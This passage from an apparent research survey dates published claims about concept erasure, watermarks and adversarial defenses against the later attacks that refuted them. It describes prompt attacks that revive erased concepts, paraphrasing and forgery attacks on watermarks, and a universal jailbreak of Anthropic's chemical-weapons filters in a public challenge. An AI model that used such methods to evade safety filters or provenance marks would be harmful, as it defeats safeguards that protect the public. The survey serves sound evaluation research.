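As with some unlearning tests, the search may also have taught the models something. Pham and colleagues used example images of each concept and an existing technique designed to add new concepts to a generator. They show that the artificial words also work in the original generator, which fits their view that erasure mostly breaks the link between a concept and its name. But they did not run the same search on a generator that had never seen the concept, so the study is better evidence against the claim that erasure "cannot be circumvented" than against the claim that concepts are "permanently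 removed".

Three more groups published re-tests that autumn. On 12 September, Chin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Prompting4Debugging* that they could alter around half of the prompts counted as safe in existing benchmarks to bypass many safety mechanisms, including concept removal. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) published *Ring-A-Bell!* on 16 October. Two days later, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published *To Generate or Not?*, stating in its full title that such models are "still easy" to turn to unsafe images. These papers appeared 183, 217 and 219 days after the original claim, but the claim's lag is measured to the earlier August study. Gandikota and colleagues formally published their method at a conference in October 2023, so a lag measured from the conference would be negative.

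### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Gandikota and Bau, two designers of the 2023 method, and Pham and Hegde, who refuted it, published a re-test with other colleagues. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) states that it "remains unclear how thoroughly these methods erase the target concept", a much weaker claim than "cannot be circumvented". A coder could enter May 2025 as the latest date by which Gandikota and Bau had acknowledged the problem, about 21 months after the refutation.

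Lu and colleagues propose that an erasure method might make the model less likely to produce the concept at all, or might only interfere with how a prompt guides the model. They combine attacks, probes of the model's internal states and an analysis of what the model draws in place of the concept. They find a tension between resisting adversarial prompts and limiting side effects. These side effects can be large. In the 2023 figures, erasing one object with Gandikota's method lowered average recognition of the other nine objects from 72.8% to 52.1%.

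Newer papers mostly report weaknesses in older methods to motivate a replacement. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (March 2026) claimed to make concepts "much harder to recover" by training on many descriptions of a concept instead of one keyword, and reported that keyword-based methods remained vulnerable. *Beyond Text Prompts* (April 2026) made a similar point about differently worded prompts and proposed using images as well as text. Both papers' new claims enter the dataset as censored. Their refutations of older methods deserve extra checking because the authors benefit when those methods do badly.

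Two papers from autumn 2026 look inside models after concept erasure. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits them with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into features that people can try to interpret. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) is about working out from an altered model which concept its developer erased. That would reveal something a developer might want to keep secret, but it doesn't refute a claim that the model can no longer draw the concept.

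### Why one line took years and the other months

One possible reason for the difference is the size of the field. Four groups published re-tests of image erasure within 78 days, which suggests that many people were looking for flaws. But the word-embedding paper also got attention. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe it as one of the ten most cited papers from NeurIPS 2016, although that ranking is undated and may include citations from after the refutation. Citation counts also don't measure how many people test a claim, so the number of potential testers could still explain part of the difference, but this is conjecture.

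The availability of code explains less. Gandikota and colleagues released code, weights and a demonstration, which must have helped the testers. But Bolukbasi's group also released code, and Gonen and Goldberg worked from a released embedding. Outsiders could have run the same tests much earlier unless that release came late, and the available dates don't show whether it did.

An existing tradition of attacks fits the dates better. By 2023, researchers had spent years breaking defenses for image classifiers, and Pham and colleagues could use a standard technique on most of the seven methods. Gonen and Goldberg also used standard tools, clustering and classification, which were routine long before 2016. Researchers in a neighboring field were already attacking published defenses when the debiasing paper appeared in July 2016, and Carlini and Wagner refuted defensive distillation that same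 month. Bias researchers may have been slow to adopt the habit because a biased embedding has no obvious attacker. This too is conjecture, although GN-GloVe offers some support, since it was published two years after the first method and failed the same tests.

The wording of the claims may also have affected how quickly they were refuted. People are probably more likely to challenge a claim that a method "cannot be circumvented" than a bias score of zero, which looks like a finished measurement.

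Two lines of work are too few to tell these reasons apart. As in the batch re-evaluations, most of the lags share an end date, so the contrast between lags of years and lags of months depends largely on when two small groups ran their tests. GN-GloVe's lag of 60 to 454 days could even be shorter than the lag for Gandikota's method.

### A proof about linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., June 2023) made a much narrower claim about erasure from a model's internal representations. It proved that its method prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept, while changing the representation as little as possible. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

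For a concept with two groups, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the method as

$$r(E) = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (E - \mu)$$

Here $E$ is the original vector, $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how their entries vary together. The formula first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the one direction in which the two groups' averages differ. The formula removes that direction and undoes the rescaling, which leaves both groups with the same average.

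Equal averages are enough for the proof. Suppose a linear classifier gives each vector $x$ a score $s(x)$, and $\ell(s, z)$ is the penalty for that score when the true group is $z$. The average score is the same number, $\bar{s}$, in both groups. For any convex penalty, which includes those that researchers normally use to train linear classifiers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s(x), z) \mid z\big] \ \ge\ \ell(\bar{s}, z)$$

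Giving every vector the score $\bar{s}$ is therefore at least as good as using the classifier, and a constant score contains no information about the group.

The proof covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may still recover the erased concept. Suppose that after erasure, group A consists of the points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and group B of $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, all equally common. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so training a linear classifier gains nothing. But the product of a point's coordinates is always 1 in group A and $-1$ in group B, so a classifier that can multiply them is right every time. This doesn't refute the claim by Belrose and colleagues, because multiplication isn't linear.

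Even a linear classifier can appear to contradict the proof if the tester changes the measure. A straight line that separates $(1, 1)$ from the other three points gets 75% right if that side is labeled A and the other side B. Accuracy is not a convex penalty, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks members of one group above the other. The claim's row in the dataset should therefore name the penalty as well as the type of classifier.

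Bolukbasi's group also removed a single direction, but they derived it from ten gendered word pairs rather than from the neutral words they wanted to change. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering program assigned each word to the nearer of two centers, which draws a flat boundary, so a linear rule was enough to recover most of the gender leanings. Their classifier was nonlinear, so the LEACE proof would still stand even if that classifier scored 88.88% on vectors treated with LEACE.

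Like any proved method, LEACE can fail when its assumptions aren't met, such as when a developer calculates the averages on one collection of text and uses the method on another. The averages can also match overall but differ within subgroups. If group A's average is higher among nurses and lower by the same amount among engineers, the differences cancel, but a linear classifier trained only on nurses could still find the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore separates the overall guarantee from a stricter one that applies within each category of a task.

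EleutherAI, the research group that released LEACE, also warns that a variant that uses each item's true group label during erasure removes the linear information but can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. Suppose group A has the values 0, 1 and 2 and group B has 0 and 1. Shifting each group to an average of zero gives $-1$, 0 and 1 for A and $-0.5$ and 0.5 for B. A 0 or a 1 could have come from either group before the shift, but afterwards every value belongs to only one group.

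## Claims and refutations in watermarking

Watermarking claims should be easier to code than erasure claims, because a detector scores each text or image and nobody has to argue about what information a model retains. They are still difficult to code because designers often claim that a watermark survives editing, can't be forged and doesn't lower quality, and evidence against each claim can arrive on a different date, or never.

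### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed biasing the choice of each token. Before each one, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus, $\delta$, to the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.

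A person who writes without the key will use green tokens about as often as their share of the vocabulary, $\gamma$, would suggest. The detector rebuilds the lists, which takes the key but not the model, and counts the green tokens:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $G$ is the number of green ones, and $z$ is how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected value. In an example from the paper, a passage of 36 tokens should contain 9 green ones but contains 28:

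$$z = \frac{28 - 9}{\sqrt{36 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 7.3$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 2$ and a threshold of 4, the detector recognized 98.4% of 507 watermarked texts of about 200 tokens and raised no false alarms. Kirchenbauer and colleagues disclose that the watermark is weak when the model has little choice of words, for instance when it repeats a memorized passage, so failures in such cases don't refute the claim.

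They also call false alarms "statistically improbable", which is harder to check. The normal curve puts the chance of a score like the one above at about 1 in 8 trillion. If each token is green with probability 1/4, independently of the others, the exact chance is about 1 in 22 billion, roughly 350 times higher. Both chances are negligible, but the approximation understates the risk of a false alarm. A rival paper, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), reports that the z-test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts at three settings, and concludes that the approximation is unsuitable for detection. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (September 2026) compared the scores of 4,000 unmarked texts with the normal curve and found maximum gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points.

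A coder can't count either result as a refutation without matching the thresholds. The original finding of zero false alarms is also weak evidence, because if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test on 500 texts would still find none about 61% of the time.

### Paraphrasing the marked text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues posted their paper on 24 January 2023. In its May 2024 revision, they state that the watermark "degrades gracefully under attack", and a coder should check whether the first version makes the same claim. Their threat model allows an attacker to use other language models only if they are "much weaker" than the watermarked model, requires the text to stay about as good, and excludes rewriting by hand.

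The designers tested the watermark by having a smaller model replace words in marked texts. They measured the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a marked text above an unmarked one. Replacing up to 10% of the words lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing up to 30% weakened the mark more, but it also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model.

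On 17 March, 52 days after the claim, Sadasivan and colleagues reported that a lightweight paraphrasing program could evade detectors, including those for watermarks. The same month, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a larger paraphraser in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They had two watermarked models write 300-token texts, rewrote each text once, and set the detector to flag 1% of human-written texts.

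| Rewriting | Detected, GPT-2 XL | Detected, OPT-13B | Share of protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Light | 97.1% | 96.2% | 3–4% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 84.8% | 14–15% |
| Heavy | 68.9% | 63.7% | 31–37% |
| Heavy, with reordering | 57.2% | 52.8% | 43–48% |

In the last column, the claimed value is the detection rate before rewriting, and the unprotected value is the 1% false alarm rate. Only heavy rewriting passes the 20% limit for a partial refutation. By Krishna's measure, about 94% of the most heavily rewritten texts kept roughly their original meaning. The January claim gives no detection rate for paraphrased text, so using the rate before rewriting is a coder's interpretation of "gracefully".

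These results may also fall outside the claim's threat model. Kirchenbauer's group assumed that the attacker's model was much weaker than the watermarked one, because an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write the text. Krishna's paraphraser has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion and OPT-13B has 13 billion, so the paraphraser was far larger than one of its targets and nearly as large as the other. A larger model isn't necessarily more capable, and one trained only to paraphrase may be bad at writing an essay from scratch. Even so, a strict coder would mark the GPT-2 result as out of scope and the OPT result as disputed. Krishna's study has no watermark result for GPT-3.5, the largest model it attacked.

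The lightweight paraphraser fits the threat model better, so the lag is 52 days if the first version of Sadasivan's paper reports a large enough drop.

Kirchenbauer's group replied on 7 June with a study of longer texts. They reported that, after strong paraphrasing by people, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the mark, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. This sounds like a contradiction of the March results but probably isn't. If a text keeps a constant share of green tokens, its score grows with the square root of its length. The stated false alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 4.26, so a text that just reaches it at 800 tokens would, at 300 tokens, have a score of about

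$$4.26 \times \sqrt{300/800} \approx 2.6$$

To keep false alarms at 1%, as Krishna and colleagues did, a detector should flag only texts that score above about 2.33. If the scores of rewritten texts average 2.6 and vary as much as those of unmarked text, the detector would catch about 60% of them, near the 53% to 57% that Krishna and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because people rewrote the texts in one study and a program rewrote them in the other.

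The reply therefore leaves the March results in place. Its new claim, about longer texts and human paraphrasers, gets its own row starting on 7 June 2023. Krishna's paper also contains a new claim. It proposes that developers store everything their model writes and search those records for near matches, and reports that this catches 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts.

### Does a theorem refute earlier claims?

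Sadasivan and colleagues also offered a proof that detection must eventually fail. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between human and machine text, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. Then every detector satisfies

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

At $d = 0.1$ the ceiling is 0.595, barely better than guessing. As models write more like people, $d$ shrinks and the ceiling falls towards 0.5.

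In April 2023, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replied that detection can still work when $d$ is small, for example by collecting more text. Even if $d$ is only 0.1 for a single sample, a standard inequality puts the distance between collections of 1,000 independent samples at 0.98 or more, which raises the ceiling on detector performance to nearly 1. Krishna and colleagues objected that Sadasivan's proof doesn't apply to a search through stored outputs, which works however human the text looks. A watermark also weakens the premise that $d$ is small, because the developer makes the model's text differ from human text. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the January claim, though Sadasivan's experiment may.

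Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, aimed their November proof at watermarks specifically. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without seriously lowering quality, and they prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still a good answer to the prompt.
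- The attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes in a row can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

The attacker makes many small changes and keeps only those that preserve quality. After enough steps, the result is a more or less random good answer that barely depends on the original. The attacker never used the key, so the detector has no more reason to flag this answer than any other unmarked text:

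$$\Pr[\text{detector flags the final text}] \le f + \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the detector's false alarm rate and $\varepsilon$ is the original text's remaining influence. Keeping the key secret doesn't help. A designer can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting an assumption, for example by arguing that small changes to a long proof or a working program produce few good variants. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

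Whether the theorem refutes an earlier claim depends on how broad the claim was. The theorem would contradict a claim that nobody with limited computing power could erase a watermark without ruining the text, once someone showed that both assumptions held for that system. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that a watermark survives when an attacker replaces 10% of the words, because the attacker in the proof can change any amount of the text.

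Besides proving their theorem, Zhang and colleagues carried out the attack on three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's, and on image watermarks. They reported that it removed the marks with only minor loss of quality. For the systems they tested, a coder should record the experiment as the refutation and the proof as an explanation of it. For other systems, the row should stay open with a note about the theorem. If coders reject both paraphrasing studies from March, the lag for Kirchenbauer's watermark becomes 281 to 310 days.

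A designer who announces a strong watermark after November 2023 without disputing either assumption is contradicting a proof that was already published, so the lag would be negative. Such pairs belong in the separate list for claims that had no public version when the refutation appeared.

### Editing, forgery and quality

Someone who forges a watermark adds it to a text or image that the marked model didn't produce, which could make a developer appear responsible for harmful material. Defending against forgery can make a watermark easier to remove. In Kirchenbauer's method, for example, if the green list depends only on the previous token, the designers estimate that an attacker needs about $V^2$ tokens to learn every list, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens, and the designers concede that an attacker could learn many lists with "conceivable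 effort". If the list depends on the previous two tokens, the figure rises to 125 trillion, but each word that an editor changes then disrupts the lists for two later tokens instead of one.

The designers used a single previous token in their main experiments and recommended two or three, or a more complicated rule, for better secrecy. Sadasivan and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that people could infer a hidden watermark and add it to their own text. The lag for forgery is also 52 days if they attacked a watermark that the designers considered secure, but if they attacked the single-token one, they confirmed a weakness that the designers had already disclosed. Coders therefore need to record how many previous tokens each watermark uses.

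The claim about quality is still open. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the effect on quality "negligible" and prove that a token's expected perplexity is at most $1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)\gamma$ times the original. At $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, this limit is about 4.2, which is too high to show that the effect is negligible, so the claim depends on their tests. The paraphrasing studies don't address it.

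In May 2023, Wen and colleagues introduced an image watermark called Tree-Ring in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*. An image generator starts from random noise, and Tree-Ring hides a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of that noise. The detector runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Wen and colleagues claimed that the mark was "far more robust than existing methods" against common changes such as cropping and rotation. They also claimed that it had a negligible effect on quality scores, and that only those in control of the generator could detect it.

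In June 2024, *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* reported that Tree-Ring leaves a faint pattern that hardly depends on the image's content. Its researchers could both remove and forge the watermark. In December 2024, *Hidden in the Noise*, which proposes a competing watermark, noted that removal usually requires matching images with and without the mark, while forgery does not. An attacker without such pairs may therefore be able to forge a watermark but not remove it, even when one study reports both attacks.

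The deliberate removal doesn't refute the claim about common changes such as cropping or rotation, because it used a purpose-built attack. The forgery is also hard to classify. Wen's statement about who can detect the mark is a claim of secrecy, so a coder who finds no explicit promise against forgery should record only the secrecy claim as refuted.

*Invisible Watermarks* (2024) tested the claim about common changes more directly by rebuilding Tree-Ring and running it on 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked images. On unchanged images, the detector worked as well as in the original paper. After blurring, the AUC was 0.965, compared with 0.999 in the original. After rotation, it was 0.463, compared with 0.935. If an AUC of 0.5 counts as no protection, protection was only 7% lower than originally reported after blurring, but there was none after rotation.

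A value below 0.5 is strange, however. With this many images, chance would move the AUC by only about 0.006, so the detector was systematically rating rotated marked images as slightly less marked than unmarked ones. The researchers found the same problem with two versions of the generator and concluded that Tree-Ring is fragile whenever the recovered noise differs from the original. That may be right, but the two teams could also have rotated their images differently. The row should stay provisional until a coder has compared the settings.

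| Promise | Kirchenbauer's text watermark | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Survives editing | 52 days, or 281 to 310 if only the November experiment counts | 550 to 610 days, provisional |
| Resists forgery | 52 days if the tested version was meant to be secure | 367 to 426 days if the secrecy claim counts |
| Keeps quality | Open | Open |

A single row for Tree-Ring would be misleading, as it would for RMU, because the recorded lag would be about 13 months or about 19, depending on which paper the coder found first.

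### SynthID in commercial use

The evidence about watermarks now used in commercial systems is harder to grade. The best-known is SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to AI-generated images. In April 2026, a developer using the name aloshdenny claimed to have reconstructed its hidden pattern and written a script that removes it without visible damage. Mediasat's *Розробник обійшов SynthID* (2026), a Ukrainian news report dated 21 April, describes the script as unstable and says it doesn't always work on images from newer models. The report gives no detection rates or reply from Google.

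The developer's claim that a script defeats SynthID is an unverified announcement, not yet a refutation. A refutation would need results from Google's own detector on a stated number of marked images before and after processing, plus unmarked images to measure false alarms. If Google had claimed near-perfect survival, the script would have to defeat the detector on at least a fifth of the images to pass the threshold for a partial refutation. The coder would also need to date Google's statement of what SynthID survives and the developer's first detailed post, which may predate the news report.

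Testing the rebuilt version of Tree-Ring does not replace testing the deployed product. A company can change a watermark without publishing a new paper, and a script that works on one version may fail on the next, so each version of SynthID needs its own row. Kirchenbauer's method is easier to test because outsiders can run the same published version for years.

Google continued to rely on SynthID after the April announcement. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that users could remove the visible marks while the invisible one would remain. This change is not evidence that SynthID works, and it makes a false claim more harmful, because an image without a visible mark gives viewers no warning if SynthID fails.

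Mediasat reports that the industry is moving towards C2PA, a standard for attaching cryptographically signed information about a file's origin. The signature makes this record hard to forge, but copying only the pixels leaves it behind. Stripping the record from an image therefore doesn't refute a claim that the record can't be forged.

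## Public catalogues, leaderboards and timed challenges

For image classifiers, public resources already collect some of the claims and tests that a coder would otherwise have to find paper by paper. The RobustML catalogue lists published defenses alongside outside analyses of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every defense it accepts. Neither records the dates needed to calculate a lag. A team should check whether a dataset of refutation lags already exists before building its own.

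### The RobustML catalogue

RobustML accepts defenses claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, if the designers have released their code. Each row lists the defense, the venue, the dataset, the threat model, the accuracy on unaltered images and the claimed result, and has space for outside analyses. Anyone can submit a defense or an analysis, but analysts must release their code too. These fields cover much of what a coder needs, but the main gaps are the dates and the unprotected value.

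The catalogue has only 17 claims from 14 papers, and its newest venue is NeurIPS 2019. RobustML keeps a separate list of unpublished defenses, with five claims from four proposals. One of these proposals, by Mustafa and colleagues, is still on that list even though it was published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2019.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its leaderboard with RobustML, a catalogue that focuses on adaptive attacks. RobustML runs no attacks of its own and, according to Croce and colleagues, volunteers don't submit results often enough to keep it up to date. A claim listed without an analysis may therefore have been refuted elsewhere, so a coder still has to search for refutations.

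The claimed figures also need checking, because a coder who copied them from the catalogue would record different values from one who copied them from the refuters. RobustML lists PixelDefend's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70%, while Athalye and colleagues give 46%. Using the higher figure raises the share of claimed accuracy lost from 80.4% to 87%. For random resizing and padding, RobustML lists 86% and Athalye and colleagues give 32.8%. The 86% covers only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, which may explain part of the gap.

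### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, March 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every defense. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. The fixed settings make AutoAttack the opposite of an adaptive attack, which is tailored to a particular defense. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without expert tuning.

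A test of AutoAttack covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of 49 models without a random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported, and the other differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

Measured protection was lower than claimed in all but one case, but most of the drops were small. The main results table covers 46 of the 49 models. With the unprotected value $b$ set to zero, 12 of the 46 claims lost at least 20% of their stated protection. Four of those are full refutations and eight are partial. The other 34 claims stand under the coding rules, although 33 of them were somewhat overstated. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would raise the number of refuted claims from 12 to 17.

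Setting $b$ to zero is safe for most of these rows. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes an ordinary undefended network, whose accuracy under attack is 0.0%.

The 12 refutations share an end date, so their lags have the same weakness as those from other batches. According to the leaderboard, two of the partly refuted defenses first appeared in September 2019. One fell from a claimed 68.7% to 36.45%, and the other from a claimed 57.23% to 34.22%. Their lags are between 153 and 212 days if the first version of Croce and Hein's paper already covered them. Croce and Hein note that several designers did not reply or could not supply a model or code, so the batch leaves out some of the defenses that are hardest to test.

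RobustBench turned this one-time study into a permanent leaderboard. It refuses three kinds of defense:

- networks whose gradients are generally zero, the problem behind defensive distillation;
- networks with a random component, whose answer to the same image can change from one run to the next;
- networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, which makes gradients very expensive to calculate.

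Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on them. Excluding them is sensible for a leaderboard, but any failure rate calculated from the entries will then make published defenses look more reliable than they are. The excluded groups include defenses that make gradients useless, as all seven that failed in the ICLR 2018 batch did, and defenses with a random component. Croce and Hein tested nine cases with a random component, and seven lost more than 10 points, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

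To enter RobustBench, designers must also have a public paper and hand over the trained network. They can get a temporary entry by running AutoAttack themselves, but RobustBench marks the result as unverified.

The leaderboard lists each network's accuracy with and without an attack, the best result from any other test, and the venue. It omits the test date and the accuracy the designers originally claimed, so a reader can't use it to calculate the lag or the share of claimed accuracy lost. Designers submit new entries through public requests in the project's code repository, where a coder could look for dates. The pace of new entries also seems to have slowed. As of April 2026, the newest entries on the main CIFAR-10 list were from 2024.

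A fixed set of attacks can also miss part of a failure. k-Winners-Take-All, a defense published at ICLR 2020, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, a partial refutation that removed 65% of the reported accuracy. Croce and colleagues then noticed that the attack that makes random changes had done much better than the gradient-based ones, a common sign of misleading gradients. They repeated the random attack with more starting points, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. This raised the loss to 86%, which makes it a full refutation with a later date. Before either result, Tramèr's team had included the same defense in its February 2020 batch and reduced the accuracy of a different network that used it to 0.16%.

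Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning for such cases, but AutoAttack still misses some weaknesses. One 2021 defense on the leaderboard scores 71.28% with AutoAttack but 64.20% in the strongest other test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Coders should therefore record each AutoAttack result as a pass or fail for the claim, and treat a pass as weaker evidence for the claim than a failed adaptive attack by experts.

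### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, one of the two defenses in the ICLR 2018 batch that withstood attack, is the best documented of the surviving defenses in these sources. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, June 2017) reported results for CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network kept 50.0% accuracy in a weaker test and 45.8% in the hardest one. RobustML rounds the claim to 46%.

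| Date | Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Designers' hardest test, original network | 45.8% |
| 10 December 2017 | Designers' test, released network | 47.04% |
| 21 August 2018 | Best outside attack listed by then | 44.71% |
| March 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| April 2026 | Best result on RobustBench | 44.04% |

The rise in December 2017 came from a second network released by Madry's group, not from any change in attacks. The group had trained it in the same way as the first, and it did slightly better on the same kind of test. Two networks trained by the same method can therefore differ by more than a point, which is a good reason not to call a drop of two or three points a refutation.

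Adversarial training lost 6.4% of its claimed protection when measured from the released network's 47.04%, or 3.8% when measured from the original 45.8%. Both losses are far below the 20% limit, so the claim enters the dataset as censored, with a survival time of at least 3,197 days by April 2026.

This censored claim deserves more weight than most because Madry's group released the network and researchers commonly tested new attacks on it. Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on the group's own CIFAR-10 leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points. They also warn that some attacks may have become too closely fitted to this network, so the long record is better evidence about it than about other networks trained the same way.

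The claim was also modest, since a network with 46% accuracy under attack gets more than half of the images wrong. Croce and Hein tested five CIFAR-10 defences with claimed accuracy above 58% at the same limit. Four of them lost between 40% and 60% of their claimed accuracy, which put them below the older method's 44.04%. The fifth, which used extra training data, had claimed 62.5% and kept 59.53%.

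Some tests of the method fall outside its threat model. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the group's MNIST network, which its designers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The paper notes that the network should be expected to do badly on larger changes, and that these are clearly visible. A coder would mark results beyond that limit as out of scope. The same applies to much of MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard that runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths, when a network's designers claimed protection against only one type.

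### Certified defenses

Certified defenses can survive for a stronger reason, because a proof guarantees a minimum accuracy against every attack within the threat model. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study had a proven accuracy of 93.32%, and its designers reported a tested accuracy of 96.38%. AutoAttack lowered the tested figure to 93.96%. If the proof is correct, no attack within the threat model can lower it by more than another 0.64 points.

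A network with a proven minimum accuracy under attack can be less accurate than one without. One certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and a tested accuracy of 32.64%, so a better attack could lower the tested figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.14% for Madry's network, and its accuracy under attack is also lower.

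Some certificates come from following every permitted change through the network, which is slow for large models. Randomized smoothing is more flexible. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets the network classify each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other answer has a probability of at most $p_B$, no change smaller than

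$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can alter the result. Here $r$ is a straight-line distance, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.32. The defender has to estimate both probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

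Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that robustness certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate measures how far an image is from one that would get a different answer, without showing that the current answer is right. A program that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate for all of them.

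An attacked image can have a certificate too. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly with a certified radius of 0.32. No change smaller than that can alter the answer, but a change of 0.5 may produce an image that the network gets wrong, and that image may have its own certificate with a radius of 0.1. The user sees only the second image and its certificate, and can't tell that the image was attacked. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by ruling out changes that won't work, and that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover changes such as rotation.

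None of this refutes a claim of certified accuracy, because researchers calculate that figure on images with known true labels and count only correct answers. The argument applies to the wider claim that a certified model is secure, which depends on attackers staying within the stated limit. If a paper makes both claims, the security claim gets a row only when the designers define "secure".

Talluri cites a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A bug alone doesn't refute every certificate a program has issued, so the coder needs a specific certificate that is wrong and the date someone published the counterexample.

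### Challenges that start a clock

Some designers invite outsiders to attack their systems. Madry's group opened *cifar10 challenge* (2017) in July, a month after their paper. They published the training code but kept the network secret, and asked entrants to submit altered images that would fool it. They extended the deadline to 15 October after people asked for more time. When they closed this phase on 10 December, the leaderboard listed only their own four attacks, the best of which reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%.

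That result provides almost no support for the paper's claim, because the paper allowed attackers to see the network. The group then released the network and started a second leaderboard for attackers who could see it. The first outside improvement on that list came 254 days later, on 21 August 2018, and lowered accuracy from 47.04% to 44.71%. The claim survived, so the 254 days measure how long it took somebody to submit a slightly better attack, not a refutation lag.

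Three later challenges had clearer outcomes. InstaHide is a method for scrambling private images so that other people can train a network on them without seeing the originals. In 2020 its designers published 5,000 scrambled images made from 100 private ones and challenged others to recover the originals. Carlini and colleagues reported in November that they had recovered recognizable versions. The InstaHide preprint had appeared about five weeks earlier, in October, but the designers had presented the method at a conference in July. The lag is therefore about four months if the conference version was public in July, and about five weeks if it was not.

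Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to a chatbot and what it writes back, in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get past the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that worked on every question. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000.

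The first success therefore took at most a week. Whether it refutes anything depends on the wording of the claim. In its paper, posted at the end of January, Anthropic described a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but did not claim that it would stop every jailbreak. If a coder reads the paper as making that claim, the lag is at most about two weeks.

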